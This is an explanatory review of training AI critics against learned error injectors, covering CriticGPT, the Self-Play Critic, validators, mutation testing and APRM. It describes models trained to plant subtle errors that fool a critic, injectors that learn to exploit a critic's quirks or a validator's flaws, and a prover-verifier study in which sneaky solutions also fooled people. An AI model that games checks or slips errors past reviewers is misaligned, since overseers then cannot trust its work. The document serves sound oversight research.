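# Difficulty curricula produced by an improving error injector

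## How critics are trained on inserted errors

A critic is a model that judges whether a piece of work, such as a mathematical solution or a computer program, contains an error. It often also locates the error and explains why it is wrong. Developers want critics because people can no longer reliably check everything that language models write. One way to train a critic is to insert errors into correct work and reward the critic for finding them. The model that inserts the errors is an error injector, which researchers also call a sneaky generator or a bug-injection agent.

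The injector can also be trained. If it is rewarded for each error the critic misses, its errors may become harder to find as the critic improves. This would create a curriculum, a sequence of training examples whose difficulty rises with the learner's skill. But the same reward can also lead the injector to produce errors from which the critic learns nothing.

### One planted error

Take a short problem. A jacket costs 80 dollars. The shop takes 25% off and then adds 10% sales tax to the reduced price. What does the customer pay? A correct solution runs:

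1. The discount is 25% of 80, which is 20.
2. The reduced price is 80 − 20 = 60.
3. The tax is 10% of 60, which is 6.
4. The customer pays 60 + 6 = 66.

An injector rewrites step 3 as "The tax is 10% of 80, which is 8", and the total becomes 68. The arithmetic is still correct, but the step wrongly applies the tax to the full price. The critic sees the question and the altered solution, but not the original. The critic wins if it flags step 3, and the injector wins if the critic accepts the solution.

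Before the result counts, a validator separate from the critic must confirm that the change is an error. In this example, it could compare the final answer with the known answer, 66. For software, the check can be stricter. *SWE-growth* (2026), which trains models to repair code, first requires that the clean program run and pass certain target tests. The injector's change must then apply properly and respect limits on what it may edit, and the changed program must fail the target tests. Each check yields 0 or 1 and the results are multiplied, so an item that fails any check is discarded. The changed program must also still pass certain other tests.

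Three rates describe a batch of contests. Suppose the critic reads 100 solutions with confirmed injected errors and 100 correct ones, and flags 70 of the flawed solutions and 15 of the correct ones. Its detection rate is 70% and its false-alarm rate is 15%. The injector win rate, which is the share of confirmed errors that the critic missed, is 30%. A round is one cycle in which the injector and critic compete, the developers collect the results, and training updates one or both models.

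### Free labels, and why correct work must stay in the mix

Planted errors don't need to be labelled separately, because the edit that inserts a mistake records where it is. With natural errors, which a model or person makes while trying to be right, someone has to find the mistake. For its scientific questions, *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning errors, recruited people with a degree in the subject. Three annotators looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and the project still discarded about 15% of the material. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) reports an average labelling cost of about 15 dollars per item. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also note in *SPC* that annotations on one model's mistakes may not fit the mistakes of its successors.

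A critic needs correct solutions in its training data as well as flawed ones, even though flawed ones are easy to produce. A critic that flags every solution has a detection rate of 100% and holds the injector to a win rate of zero, but it is useless, and only correct solutions can show this. One remedy is to score balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of correct solutions that the critic accepts. The critic in the jacket example scores 77.5%, while one that flags everything scores 50%, the same as a coin toss.

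Some real reviewers do flag indiscriminately. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve language models as reviewers of hardware designs, and they rejected 21–22% of the correct ones. *RPCBench* (2026), which plants false premises in requests for recommendations, found the opposite fault. Its models wrongly criticised only 24 of 4,400 clean requests but missed about half of the corrupted ones, so the two rates need to be read together.

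False alarms matter more in use than a balanced test suggests, because most real work may be sound. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect for a critic that detects 84% of security flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound code changes. If 5% of code changes contain a flaw, only 30.7% of the critic's alerts are genuine. If 1% do, only 7.8% are.

How much correct work to include is less settled. Chen and colleagues use equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps. Pahwa and colleagues draw 30% clean items in training and weight the rewards to compensate. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) reports an average benchmark score of 39.9% after training on an equal mix of critiques of correct and incorrect answers, compared with 38.6% for critiques of correct answers alone and 36.8% for critiques of incorrect answers alone. Those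 scores measure reasoning, which differs somewhat from skill at critiquing, and the paper does not claim that an equal mix is always best.

If every flawed solution has passed through the injector and no correct one has, a critic can score well by recognising the injector's style. Pahwa and colleagues therefore have the injector also write harmless edits of similar size, so that signs of editing don't reveal which solutions are flawed.

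### How reinforcement learning uses the results

In *Hide and Seek with LLMs*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2025) train an injector and a critic with reinforcement learning. Each model produces eight outputs for the same input, a rule scores each one, and training makes the better-scored outputs more likely. They subtract the group's average score from each output's score and divide the result by the group's standard deviation.

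Suppose each critique scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and two of eight are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right critique gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then favours the right critiques. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every value is zero and the critic learns nothing from the scores. Under this scheme, the critic learns from an error only while it catches that error some but not all of the time, which is much of the reason a good injector is difficult to build.

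### CriticGPT: people as the first injectors

In an earlier, manual version of this approach, people inserted the bugs. OpenAI used it in 2024 to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family that reviewed code written by ChatGPT. A contractor edited a subtle bug into one of ChatGPT's answers and explained it as if in a code review, then ranked three model-written critiques of the altered code alongside one made from that explanation (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the same person did both because someone who has just inserted a bug can easily tell whether a critique caught it. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well by those predictions.

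To keep the bugs difficult, the contractors also had to verify that a critic they had access to missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce this rule strictly, and it was lenient anyway. If a critic catches a bug with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the bug passes with probability 1 − *p*³. A bug caught half the time passes in 87.5% of cases, and one caught 95% of the time passes in about 14%. The rule would therefore remove most bugs that the critic nearly always caught but keep many that it caught more often than not. Even so, the bugs became noticeably subtler for both the critics and the research team. OpenAI updated the contractors' critic twice during the work, so much of the data targeted ChatGPT and much targeted an early version of CriticGPT.

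This already resembles a contest over successive rounds, with contractors acting as the injector. Critics trained only on critiques of unmodified code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs than critics whose training included planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters agreed less without a known bug to refer to, which made the reward less reliable. On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of comparisons.

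Critics that invented more problems also tended to catch more real ones, so a higher detection rate could come partly from more false claims. The contractors' bugs were also more severe on average than ChatGPT's own and harder for people to spot. The version of CriticGPT without an added search step learned to overlook kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues suggested using models to insert the bugs as a natural next step, hoping the errors would be more like those a model makes unprompted.

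### Why a fixed set of errors stops teaching

A fixed collection of errors is easier to build than a learned injector, and a critic trained on it will improve until it catches most of them. The remaining examples then provide little training signal. The errors may also be too regular. Zou and colleagues argue that static errors tend to follow surface patterns, which a model can learn to recognise without learning to check the reasoning. Consistent with this, *RTLReviewBench* reports that reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs written by language models but only 9 of 504 mechanically planted ones in the same hardware designs. The planted bugs may be easier to catch because they can change a single visible symbol, while the real ones sit in code that a model generated to look right.

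Training on a fixed set of inserted errors can fail even when the errors are carefully designed. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) studied the mistakes that models tended to make on each task and planted imitations of them in 20% of the training solutions, but the models still failed to learn to correct themselves. Self-correction is a different task from reviewing another model's work, so this result only suggests that critics might have the same problem.

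The work that a critic reviews also changes. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), a critic gives feedback to a model that is learning to act in simulated environments. On an online-shopping task, the model with a frozen critic did well early, but its progress then slowed and it fell behind the model whose critic kept learning. The paper's explanation is that the learner's later mistakes were subtler than the ones the frozen critic was suited to. The training curves are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

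Pahwa and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They tested their critic on four applications absent from training and measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. The critic scored 59.3% after supervised training alone, 60.8% after training against a frozen injector, and 64.8% after training against an injector that adapted. The total gain was only 5.5 points, and most of it depended on the injector continuing to change.

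### What a learned injector may produce

An injector that adapts need not adapt usefully. The jacket problem is enough to show four possible fates.

| Fate | Example | Injector win rate | Effect on the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors grow subtler in step with the critic | The tax falls on the full price, in wording that matches the other steps | Stays away from both extremes | It learns to check what the tax applies to |
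| Errors stay too easy | 80 − 20 = 600 | Near zero | Almost none |
| The "errors" are false | The solution adds tax first (88) and then takes 25% off, which also gives 66 | High, if the validator wrongly confirms them | It learns to flag correct work |
| Nobody can catch the errors | The question refers to a tax table that the critic cannot see, and the solution uses 9% instead of 10% | Near 100% | It learns nothing, or learns to guess |

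An injector and a critic trained against each other can both improve, at least for a time. In experiments by Pahwa and colleagues, the injector's success against the original critic rose from 0.19 to 0.37, and the critic's balanced accuracy against the original injector rose from 62% to 89%. The injector's success against the current critic averaged 0.14 with no significant trend, so that measure alone would not have shown that both had improved. The critic's training reward is also an unreliable guide, because it keeps rising when the injector stops improving.

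Studies have also found errors that were easy to catch, false, or out of the critic's reach. Chen and colleagues found that their first injector was weaker than their first critic, so its errors were easy to catch. In *RTLReviewBench*, false errors made most reviewers seem to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one trained generator, until an audit found faults in the simulation checks that had confirmed those bugs. McAleese and colleagues sampled many solutions to hard programming-contest problems and used test suites to separate right from wrong. They could find pairs in which people struggled to pick the correct program, and a single critique from their critic did not help significantly. Those errors were real, and a better critic might have caught them, but the critic they had was practically unable to.

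A high injector win rate also doesn't show how many of the real, catchable errors are subtle for any reader and how many exploit a quirk of one critic. Suppose the critic has learned to accept any step that begins "Checking this again". The injector can then put that phrase before 80 − 20 = 600 and win, even though the mistake is obvious. Training on such examples may help by removing the quirk, but it does little for the critic's ability to find errors in general. Pahwa and colleagues note that a reviewer is least able to catch the flaws introduced by a model from its own family, so the danger is greater when the injector and critic share an origin.

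Some evidence suggests that pressure from one critic can produce errors that other readers also find hard to spot. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write wrong solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that a smaller model would accept. Over the rounds, people working under time limits also became worse at spotting the flaws, although the training never used their judgements. The experiment covers one simple domain with known answers, and an average fall in human accuracy does not show that every successful error was subtle. Testing whether a particular error is subtle in general requires showing it to a reader other than the critic it fooled.

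## A complete training loop: the Self-Play Critic

The Self-Play Critic (SPC) runs this kind of contest from start to finish on mathematical problems. Its critic judges a solution one step at a time. Given the problem, the solution so far and the latest step, it writes a short analysis followed by a verdict of correct or incorrect. The injector is given the same material with a correct latest step, and rewrites that step to make it wrong. Chen and colleagues ran two rounds of the contest, and their first attempt at round 2 made the critic worse.

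### Two players from one model

Both players start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters. Before they compete, each learns its role through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples. The examples come from PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 model-written reasoning steps labeled for correctness by people.

PRM800K contains many pairs of steps, one right and one wrong, that continue the same partial solution. Chen and colleagues gave such pairs to GPT-4 and had it explain how to turn the right step into the wrong one. GPT-4 first had to choose one of five error types: a logical error, a calculation error, a misreading of the problem's conditions, a wrong rule or formula, or a wrong approach. They then trained the injector on about 13,000 of these explanations to pick a type, plan the change and write the flawed step.

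To create the critic's training data, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, wrote long critiques of PRM800K steps, and GPT-4o condensed them. The critic then trained on the roughly 21,800 critiques whose verdicts agreed with the human labels. The two resulting models are called Sneaky-0 and Critic-0, and later versions are numbered by round.

Chen and colleagues' claim that the method eliminates manual labelling of steps is true only of the contest, because both players got their initial skill from PRM800K's human labels.

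### From an altered step to a confirmed error

To produce fresh solutions for the injector to corrupt, three solvers, language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each attempt problems from PRM800K's training set four times. Chen and colleagues discard problems that a solver never gets right. About 90% of the data comes from problems that the solver gets right once or twice in four attempts, and the rest comes from easier ones. They then take one step from each correct solution and pass it to the injector.

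One of the paper's examples is to convert the binary number 1011001 to base 4. The correct step combines the digits into 1121. The injector chose a calculation error and wrote 11121, which changes the value from 89 to 345.

To confirm that a change is an error, the validator has the solver that wrote the solution complete it several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The change counts as an error only if the solver reaches the right answer in at least 75% of attempts from the original step and in none from the altered step. On most of the problems, the solver succeeds at most half the time, so it can usually reach 75% from the original step only if the work before that step has already made success much more likely. This probably favours steps late in a solution.

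The validator therefore measures how much a statement harms the solver's work, not whether the statement is false. It does not count a false statement that the solver notices and repairs, but it could count a true one that is badly misleading. The strict thresholds remove many doubtful cases but also some real errors.

### Rewards and training mixes

The critic then judges each confirmed error. If it flags the step, the critic receives +1 and the injector −1. If it accepts the step, the critic receives −1 and the injector +1. In the base-4 example, the critic flagged the step and gave the correct digits as 1121, so it received +1. The injector also receives −1 for a change that fails validation, so a harmless edit brings the same penalty as a real error that the critic catches. The critic also judges correct steps, receiving +1 for accepting one and −1 for flagging it.

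Chen and colleagues balance these outcomes in the training data rather than using their natural proportions. In each round they collect 6,000 examples for the injector, split equally among changes that failed to derail the solver, confirmed errors that the critic caught, and confirmed errors that it missed. For the critic they collect 6,400 examples in round 1 and 6,800 in round 2, half of them right verdicts and half wrong ones. Round 2 training pools the data from both rounds, so the injector learns from about 12,000 examples.

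The proportions matter because training subtracts the average reward of all samples from each reward, according to slides by Chen and colleagues. For the injector, the average of +1, −1 and −1 is −1/3, so a winning error counts for +4/3 and each kind of failure for −2/3. The critic's average is zero, so its right and wrong verdicts count for +1 and −1. The two models do not compete while they learn, and a further penalty discourages both from straying far from their starting behaviour.

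The critic judges each confirmed error four times, and its verdicts often disagree. When they do, Chen and colleagues pair a right verdict with a wrong one on the same step, so that the two examples differ only in the critic's reasoning. They measured the benefit on 1,700 correct and 1,700 incorrect steps from ProcessBench, a human-labeled test of steps written by twelve language models. After one round, the critic trained on pairs scored 76.8% and one trained without them scored 75.0%. Pairing limits training to errors that the critic catches some of the time, as does group scoring in the work of Zou and colleagues.

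### The second round and the balance experiment

Round 1 produced Sneaky-1 and Critic-1, both trained on contests between Sneaky-0 and Critic-0. When the two new models played each other, Sneaky-1 won only 13.2% of the time. Chen and colleagues mixed the data from this match with the data from round 1 and trained the critic on both. Its ProcessBench accuracy fell from 76.8% to 72.0%, barely above the 70.8% that Critic-0 had scored before any contest. Judging by their plot, the accuracy of a version that also left out the pairs seems to have fallen too, from 75.0% to 71.6%.

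The researchers then matched Sneaky-1 against an easier opponent, the older Critic-0, and Sneaky-1 won 32.5% of the time. They combined the data from this match with the data from round 1 and used it to train Critic-0 rather than Critic-1. The resulting model, Critic-2, scored 77.7%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to balance. A critic that wins nearly every contest may have little left to learn from them, much as chess players learn more from opponents of similar strength. *Solving QSAT problems with neural MCTS* (2021), which studies programs that learn logic games by playing themselves, makes a similar argument about an expert and a beginner. The beginner always loses, so it gets no sign of which moves are better and settles into a fixed losing strategy, while the expert gets no signal to change because it always wins.

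A rough calculation shows how imbalance could leave SPC's critic with too few useful examples. It assumes that all errors are equally hard and that the critic's four verdicts on each are independent. If the injector wins 32.5% of the time, about 78% of its errors will get at least one right and one wrong verdict, and so can supply a pair. If it wins 13.2% of the time, only about 43% will. Real errors vary in difficulty, which lowers both figures.

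But playing more contests can fix a shortage of pairs, and a shortage would normally leave a critic's performance unchanged. Imbalance is a better explanation for why Critic-1 might have stopped improving than for its loss of almost five points.

### Other explanations for the fall

The fall of 4.8 points is far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test steps, because the standard error of a score near 77% on 3,400 steps is about 0.7 points. The rise from 76.8% to 77.7% is small enough to need caution. Variation between training runs could be larger than this sampling error, and each arrangement seems to have had only one run.

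Chen and colleagues suggest that the failed run overfitted, meaning the model learned the details of its training examples at the expense of general skill. This explanation fits well if the run continued from Critic-1, which had already trained on the round 1 data and would have trained on it again. They do not say outright where the failed run started, but their released code confirms that the successful run started from Critic-0. So the two runs may have differed in their starting checkpoint as well as in their opponents.

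The two runs also differed in which model wrote the critiques. In the successful run, Critic-0 wrote all the critiques in the training data and was also the model trained on them. In the failed run, Critic-0 wrote the round 1 critiques and Critic-1 wrote the round 2 critiques, so whichever model trained on the mixture was learning partly from another model's critiques. The training formula corrects for this by weighting each critique according to how likely the current model would be to write it, but such corrections can be noisy.

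Faulty labels could also have done damage. If 5 in every 100 confirmed errors were actually harmless and the critic rightly accepted all of them, about 15% of its recorded misses would be correct verdicts when it missed 32.5 of the 100, and 38% when it missed only 13.2. As the critic improved, a larger share of its penalties would therefore be for correct verdicts. The 5% is hypothetical, but the effect requires no greater imbalance of skill than Chen and colleagues measured.

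Evidence from outside SPC also makes imbalance look less decisive. *SPACE* (2025) compares four methods that fine-tune a language model against the outputs of its own earlier versions. Most of the gains came in the first two iterations, and three of the four methods got worse after their peak. In Pahwa and colleagues' experiments, the injector's success rate against the current critic averaged 14%, close to the 13.2% in SPC's failed match, yet the critic kept improving. The comparison is loose, because their task was reviewing code and their training procedure was different, but it suggests that an injector win rate of 13% need not ruin a critic.

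Tests of matchmaking itself are also inconclusive. *Diversifying AI* (2023) compares six ways of choosing opponents within groups of chess-playing agents and finds that none has a significant advantage. Those agents trained together, though, and the choice of opponent may matter more when one side wins almost every game.

Two further runs would separate many of these possibilities. One would train Critic-0 on the data from the unbalanced match, keeping the starting checkpoint fixed. The other would train Critic-0 on twice as much data from Sneaky-0. Critic-2 learned from 13,200 examples and Critic-1 from 6,400, so some of the small gain in round 2 may come from the extra data rather than the better injector.

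Only the injector improved between the two rounds of data that trained Critic-2. Critic-0 was the critic in both rounds, and Critic-2 was not developed from Critic-1, so the successful arrangement was also less of an arms race than the word "round" implies. The one time the training data included an improved critic's own contests, the result was the fall to 72.0%.

Other designs are meant to prevent a large skill gap between the players. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a nearly identical game in which one player trains for five updates while the other is frozen, and then they switch. This keeps either player from getting far ahead before the other can respond. The injector receives 0 for a real error that the critic catches and −1 only for failing to make an error, so even an injector that rarely wins learns to prefer real errors to harmless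 edits. The critic's training data also includes errors from past injectors.

In *Seirênes* (2026), an adversary adds misleading hints to problems, and its reward is the resulting drop in the solver's success rate. If the solver always gets a problem right unaided, this reward can't fall below zero, so the adversary isn't penalized for failing to mislead a solver that is too strong for it.

### Results by round

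Chen and colleagues tested all three critics on steps from ProcessBench, the held-out part of PRM800K, and DeltaBench, a benchmark of long solutions introduced in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*. Each test contains equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, so the averages below are balanced accuracy.

| Test and measure (%) | Critic-0 | Critic-1 | Critic-2 |
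|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, average | 70.8 | 76.8 | 77.7 |
| PRM800K, average | 71.0 | 72.8 | 75.8 |
| PRM800K, errors detected | 74.2 | 86.1 | 76.9 |
| PRM800K, correct steps accepted | 67.8 | 59.4 | 74.8 |
| DeltaBench, average | 54.9 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| DeltaBench, errors detected | 64.0 | 49.3 | 52.8 |
| DeltaBench, correct steps accepted | 45.9 | 68.4 | 68.2 |

All three averages rose in both rounds. On ProcessBench, most of the gain came in round 1. In round 2, accuracy rose slightly on three of its four problem sets but fell from 70.3% to 69.2% on the olympiad-level set, Omni-MATH.

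For comparison, the model that wrote the raw critiques for the critic's initial training scored 75.2% on ProcessBench. Critic-0 scored well below that model, but after self-play its successors scored slightly above 75.2%.

On DeltaBench, Critic-2 has a higher average score than Critic-0 but detects fewer errors. Its detection rate on the test's 771 incorrect steps is 52.8%, down from 64.0%, so it misses about 86 more errors. The average rises only because Critic-2 accepts many more correct steps, raising about 172 fewer false alarms. A developer who wanted to catch as many errors as possible in long solutions would be better off with Critic-0, the version from before self-play training.

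Critic-2 flags far fewer steps than Critic-0 did, but it distinguishes right steps from wrong ones better. On DeltaBench, the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate grew from about 10 points to 21. Leniency alone would have lowered both rates together and changed the gap little.

The critic's tendency to flag errors can be unstable. After round 1, the model, Critic-1, flagged much more often than its predecessor on PRM800K, where the detection and false-alarm rates both rose, but much less often on DeltaBench. By the end of round 2, the detection rate on PRM800K was only 2.7 points above its starting value, while the share of correct steps accepted had risen by 7 points.

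On both tests for which Chen and colleagues report the two rates separately, the critic improved more by raising fewer false alarms than by catching more errors. This is odd for training meant to supply harder errors. Fewer false alarms are still useful, but much of the improvement may come from the correct steps in the training data, which never passed through the injector.

The critic also helped another model solve problems. Chen and colleagues had it check each step as the solver worked, and the solver rewrote any flagged step up to five times. This raised the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters from 78.0% to 83.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

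On the 30-problem AIME 2024 exam, the same solver scored 16.7% (five correct answers) with a majority vote over five attempts and 23.3% (seven correct answers) when the critic guided those attempts. On the same exam, a solver that already reasoned at length did slightly worse with the critic's help (52.6%) than without it (53.8%).

### How far the injector improved

Chen and colleagues measured the injector's progress by testing each version against fixed critics. *SPICE* (2025), which trains a model that writes questions against a model that answers them, similarly compares later versions of each model with a fixed early checkpoint. The answering model improved more slowly when the question-writing model was not trained.

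The table gives the values that Chen and colleagues plotted, plus a last column that estimates the share of all the injector's attempts that both derail the solver and beat Critic-0. The estimate is the rate of derailing the solver multiplied by the win rate against Critic-0.

| Injector | Derails the solver (%) | Beats Critic-0 (%) | Beats Critic-1 (%) | Derails the solver and beats Critic-0 (%) |
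|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaky-0 | 21.5 | 20.6 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Sneaky-1 | 25.4 | 32.5 | 13.2 | 8.3 |
| Sneaky-2 | 33.6 | 30.3 | 14.8 | 10.2 |
| Sneaky-1, trained without the solver's reward | 12.1 | 19.6 | 8.7 | 2.4 |

The injector's win rate against Critic-0 rises from 20.6% to 32.5% with Sneaky-1, then falls to 30.3% with Sneaky-2. The drop does not necessarily mean that Sneaky-2 is worse, because each win rate counts only the errors that derailed the solver, and those errors differ between injectors. Sneaky-2 derailed the solver more often, and its extra errors may have included some that were easier to spot. Across all attempts, Sneaky-2 had the highest rate of errors that both derailed the solver and got past Critic-0.

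One round of training raised the injector's win rate against Critic-0 by almost 12 points, but its win rate against Critic-1 by only about one. Critic-1 had trained only on Sneaky-0's errors, yet it caught 86.8% of Sneaky-1's. Much of what Sneaky-1 learned therefore seems to have exploited weaknesses of Critic-0 that Critic-1 no longer had. If Sneaky-1's errors had become much harder for any reader to spot, Critic-1 should have caught fewer of them.

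The last row of the table comes from an experiment in which Sneaky-1 trained without the changes that had failed to derail the solver, so it learned only which real errors fool the critic. In this experiment, 12.1% of its changes derailed the solver, about half the rate for the normally trained Sneaky-1 and well below the rate for Sneaky-0, which had no self-play training.

More surprisingly, its win rate against Critic-0 also dropped, to 19.6%, even though it had trained only to fool Critic-0. This is plausibly because the easiest way to get a change past a critic is to make it harmless. An injector that drifts toward harmless changes produces few real errors, and those that survive validation may be its clumsier ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the injector needs rewards from both the solver and the critic.

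With both rewards in place, the critic still improved faster than the injector. Sneaky-0 won 20.6% of its contests against Critic-0, but after each had trained for a round, the new injector won only 13.2% against the new critic. If the injector had drifted towards errors that no critic could catch, its win rate would have risen, and none of the win rates that Chen and colleagues report reaches one third. Their problem was that the injector was too weak to keep the critic learning.

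Training used small models, however, and stopped after two rounds, and a penalty kept both players close to their starting behaviour. The published win rates omit a match between Sneaky-2 and Critic-2, which would have shown whether the gap was still widening.

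## Checking that an inserted error is real

An injector that is rewarded whenever the critic accepts its work can earn the reward with a real error that the critic misses or with a harmless change that the critic should accept. As the critic improves, it catches more of the real errors but accepts harmless changes as often as before, so only the validator keeps the injector from switching to harmless changes.

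Even a validator that rarely confirms harmless changes can reward the injector for making them. Suppose it confirms 90% of real errors and 5% of harmless changes, and the critic flags 10% of the harmless ones. The injector wins when the validator confirms a change and the critic misses it, so a harmless change wins 4.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.90). A real error wins with probability 0.90 × (1 − *d*), where *d* is the critic's detection rate for real errors. The two are equal at *d* = 95%, and against any better critic the injector wins more often with harmless changes. The 5% is also an average across harmless changes. If the injector finds one kind that the validator always confirms, it wins with that change 90% of the time.

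### Better critics make the reward noisier

False errors distort the reward more as the critic improves, even if the injector never learns to exploit the validator. The rough estimate for SPC's failed run suggested the same. Suppose the validator confirms 1,000 errors, 50 of which are false, and the critic flags 10% of the false ones. The critic accepts the other 45, and each counts as a win for the injector.

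| Detection rate on real errors | Real errors missed | False errors accepted | False share of the injector's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 190 | 45 | 19% |
| 90% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 45 | 49% |
| 98% | 19 | 45 | 70% |

The figures are illustrative, not measured. In the last row, most of the critic's penalties for misses are for verdicts that were correct, which pushes it towards false alarms. The injector learns mostly from harmless changes, which would tend to raise the 5%.

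*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, reports that adjusting rewards to compensate for such errors requires known error rates and fails when the wrong labels line up with the model's own tendencies. The validator's error rate also changes as a learned injector trains. The review finds only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

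Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) measured something close to the effect in the table in *Adversarial NLI*. A model judged whether a statement followed from a passage, contradicted it or did neither, and people were asked to write statements that it would misclassify. Other people then checked the examples that had fooled the model. In round 1 the model disagreed with the writer's label on 29.68% of examples, but checkers confirmed the label on only 18.33% of all examples, so about 38% of the disagreements went unconfirmed. In round 2, against a stronger model, the figures were 16.59% and 8.07%, and the unconfirmed share rose to 51%, where it stayed in round 3.

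Unconfirmed wins fell from 11.4% to 8.9% of all examples, but confirmed wins fell faster. The arithmetic predicts this pattern, but the comparison isn't a clean test. An unconfirmed label may be ambiguous rather than wrong, and Nie and colleagues also allowed writers more attempts after round 1 and introduced new kinds of text in round 3.

### Equivalent mutants

Software testers have dealt with harmless changes for decades. In mutation testing, a tool makes small changes to a program to check whether the program's tests detect them. Each changed version is called a mutant, and a test that fails on a mutant "kills" it. Some mutants survive because the tests are weak, and others because the change makes no difference to what the program does. The harmless ones are called equivalent mutants, and no general procedure can identify them all, because deciding whether two programs behave identically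 is undecidable.

*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites estimates that 4% to 39% of mutants in real software are equivalent, and *Mutation Analysis* (2022) gives 10% to 40%. For *LLMorpheus* (2024), which uses a language model to write the mutants, two researchers inspected 50 surviving mutants from each project. Real faults outnumbered equivalent mutants by more than three to one, but the language model still produced significantly more equivalent mutants than a conventional tool. None of these generators was rewarded when its mutants survived, and an injector that is would presumably produce more equivalent ones.

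Language models do not reliably recognise harmless changes. In *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging* (2025), models flagged 1,341 mutants as equivalent to the original code, but tests killed 599 of them. At least 599 of the flags, or about 45%, were therefore wrong.

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a simpler safeguard. Meta's engineers review only tests that kill a mutant, and a killed mutant cannot be equivalent to the original code. The system also uses a language model to screen for equivalent mutants, but only to save computation.

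Mutation testing and critic training differ in which mistake is worse. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) notes that testers worry more about discarding a real fault as equivalent, because they lose a potentially useful test case. With a learned injector, accepting a harmless change is probably worse, because the injector will produce more of whatever the check accepts.

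### What each validator lets through and shuts out

Validators for injected errors mostly check whether a solver still succeeds, how the change compares with a reference solution, or whether a test fails.

| Validator | False errors it may confirm | Real errors it may discard |
|---|---|---|
| A solver's later success | True statements that mislead the solver | Errors the solver repairs, and errors that leave the final answer right |
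| Comparison with a reference step | Correct steps that take another route | Errors that need heavy rewriting or have no symbolic form |
| Test execution | Harmless changes that break a faulty test | Faults that no test reaches |

In the jacket problem, a check based on a solver's success can disagree with a comparison to the reference step. Suppose the injector adds the tax before the discount, giving 88. A solver then takes 25% off and reaches the correct answer, 66, so a success-based check such as SPC's rejects the change as an inserted error. A comparison with the reference step could wrongly confirm it as an error, because the reference has 60 at that step instead of 88.

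A solver's success is weak evidence that an inserted error isn't real, because solvers often succeed despite real errors. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of models that think at length before answering. Three versions of DeepSeek-R1 reached the right final answer without correcting the mistake in their reasoning in 55–78% of cases on grade-school problems and 41–59% on harder competition problems. A fourth model, Qwen3-4B, more often corrected the mistake openly, in 42.7% of the grade-school cases and 81.9% of the competition ones.

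Requiring failure on repeated attempts makes such a check even stricter. If a solver recovers from an error 30% of the time, and the validator requires it to fail all four independent attempts, the error passes only 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

Some of these losses matter little. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) describes Gemini 3 Flash labelling an inserted arithmetic error as a typo and recomputing the value, and an error that a solver spots so easily is not subtle. The more serious losses are faults that nobody repairs and that happen not to change the result. *SecondChance* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can recover from errors, found such faults outside mathematics too. In AppWorld, a simulated environment of everyday apps, 40 of 84 successful continuations left the original error in place.

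A check based on failure therefore limits how subtle a confirmed error can be, and this limit becomes stricter as solvers improve. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found some self-correction in every model it tested. All of the models lost meaningful accuracy after an inserted error except DeepSeek-R1, which was the best at restarting its reasoning. With the same injector, a developer who used R1 as the solver would confirm far fewer errors than one who used a weaker model.

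Running tests gives firmer evidence, because a failing test shows that the program's behaviour changed. Developers can also check the change itself. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), for example, requires every altered file to help trigger the bug. But a failing test proves a fault only if the test is correct, and some tests in *RTLReviewBench* were wrong.

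With any method, a stricter threshold accepts fewer bad problems but rejects more good ones. *VeRA* (2026), which generates new mathematics problems by program, has a judge model classify five candidate answers, some right and some altered. On 50 problems with human judgements, requiring four correct classifications accepted one bad problem and rejected three good ones, while requiring all five accepted no bad problems but rejected fourteen good ones. Rejecting eleven more good problems to remove one bad one may be excessive for a fixed batch, but it could be justified if an injector would otherwise learn to repeat that mistake.

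### APRM: rewards and training

APRM, the adversarial method of Juneja and colleagues, uses a reference solution. Its injector rewrites steps from the worked solutions in the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and a program called the correctness oracle checks whether the result is wrong. The critic, a process reward model, labels each step of a solution correct or incorrect. The injector and critic both start from Llama-3.1-8B.

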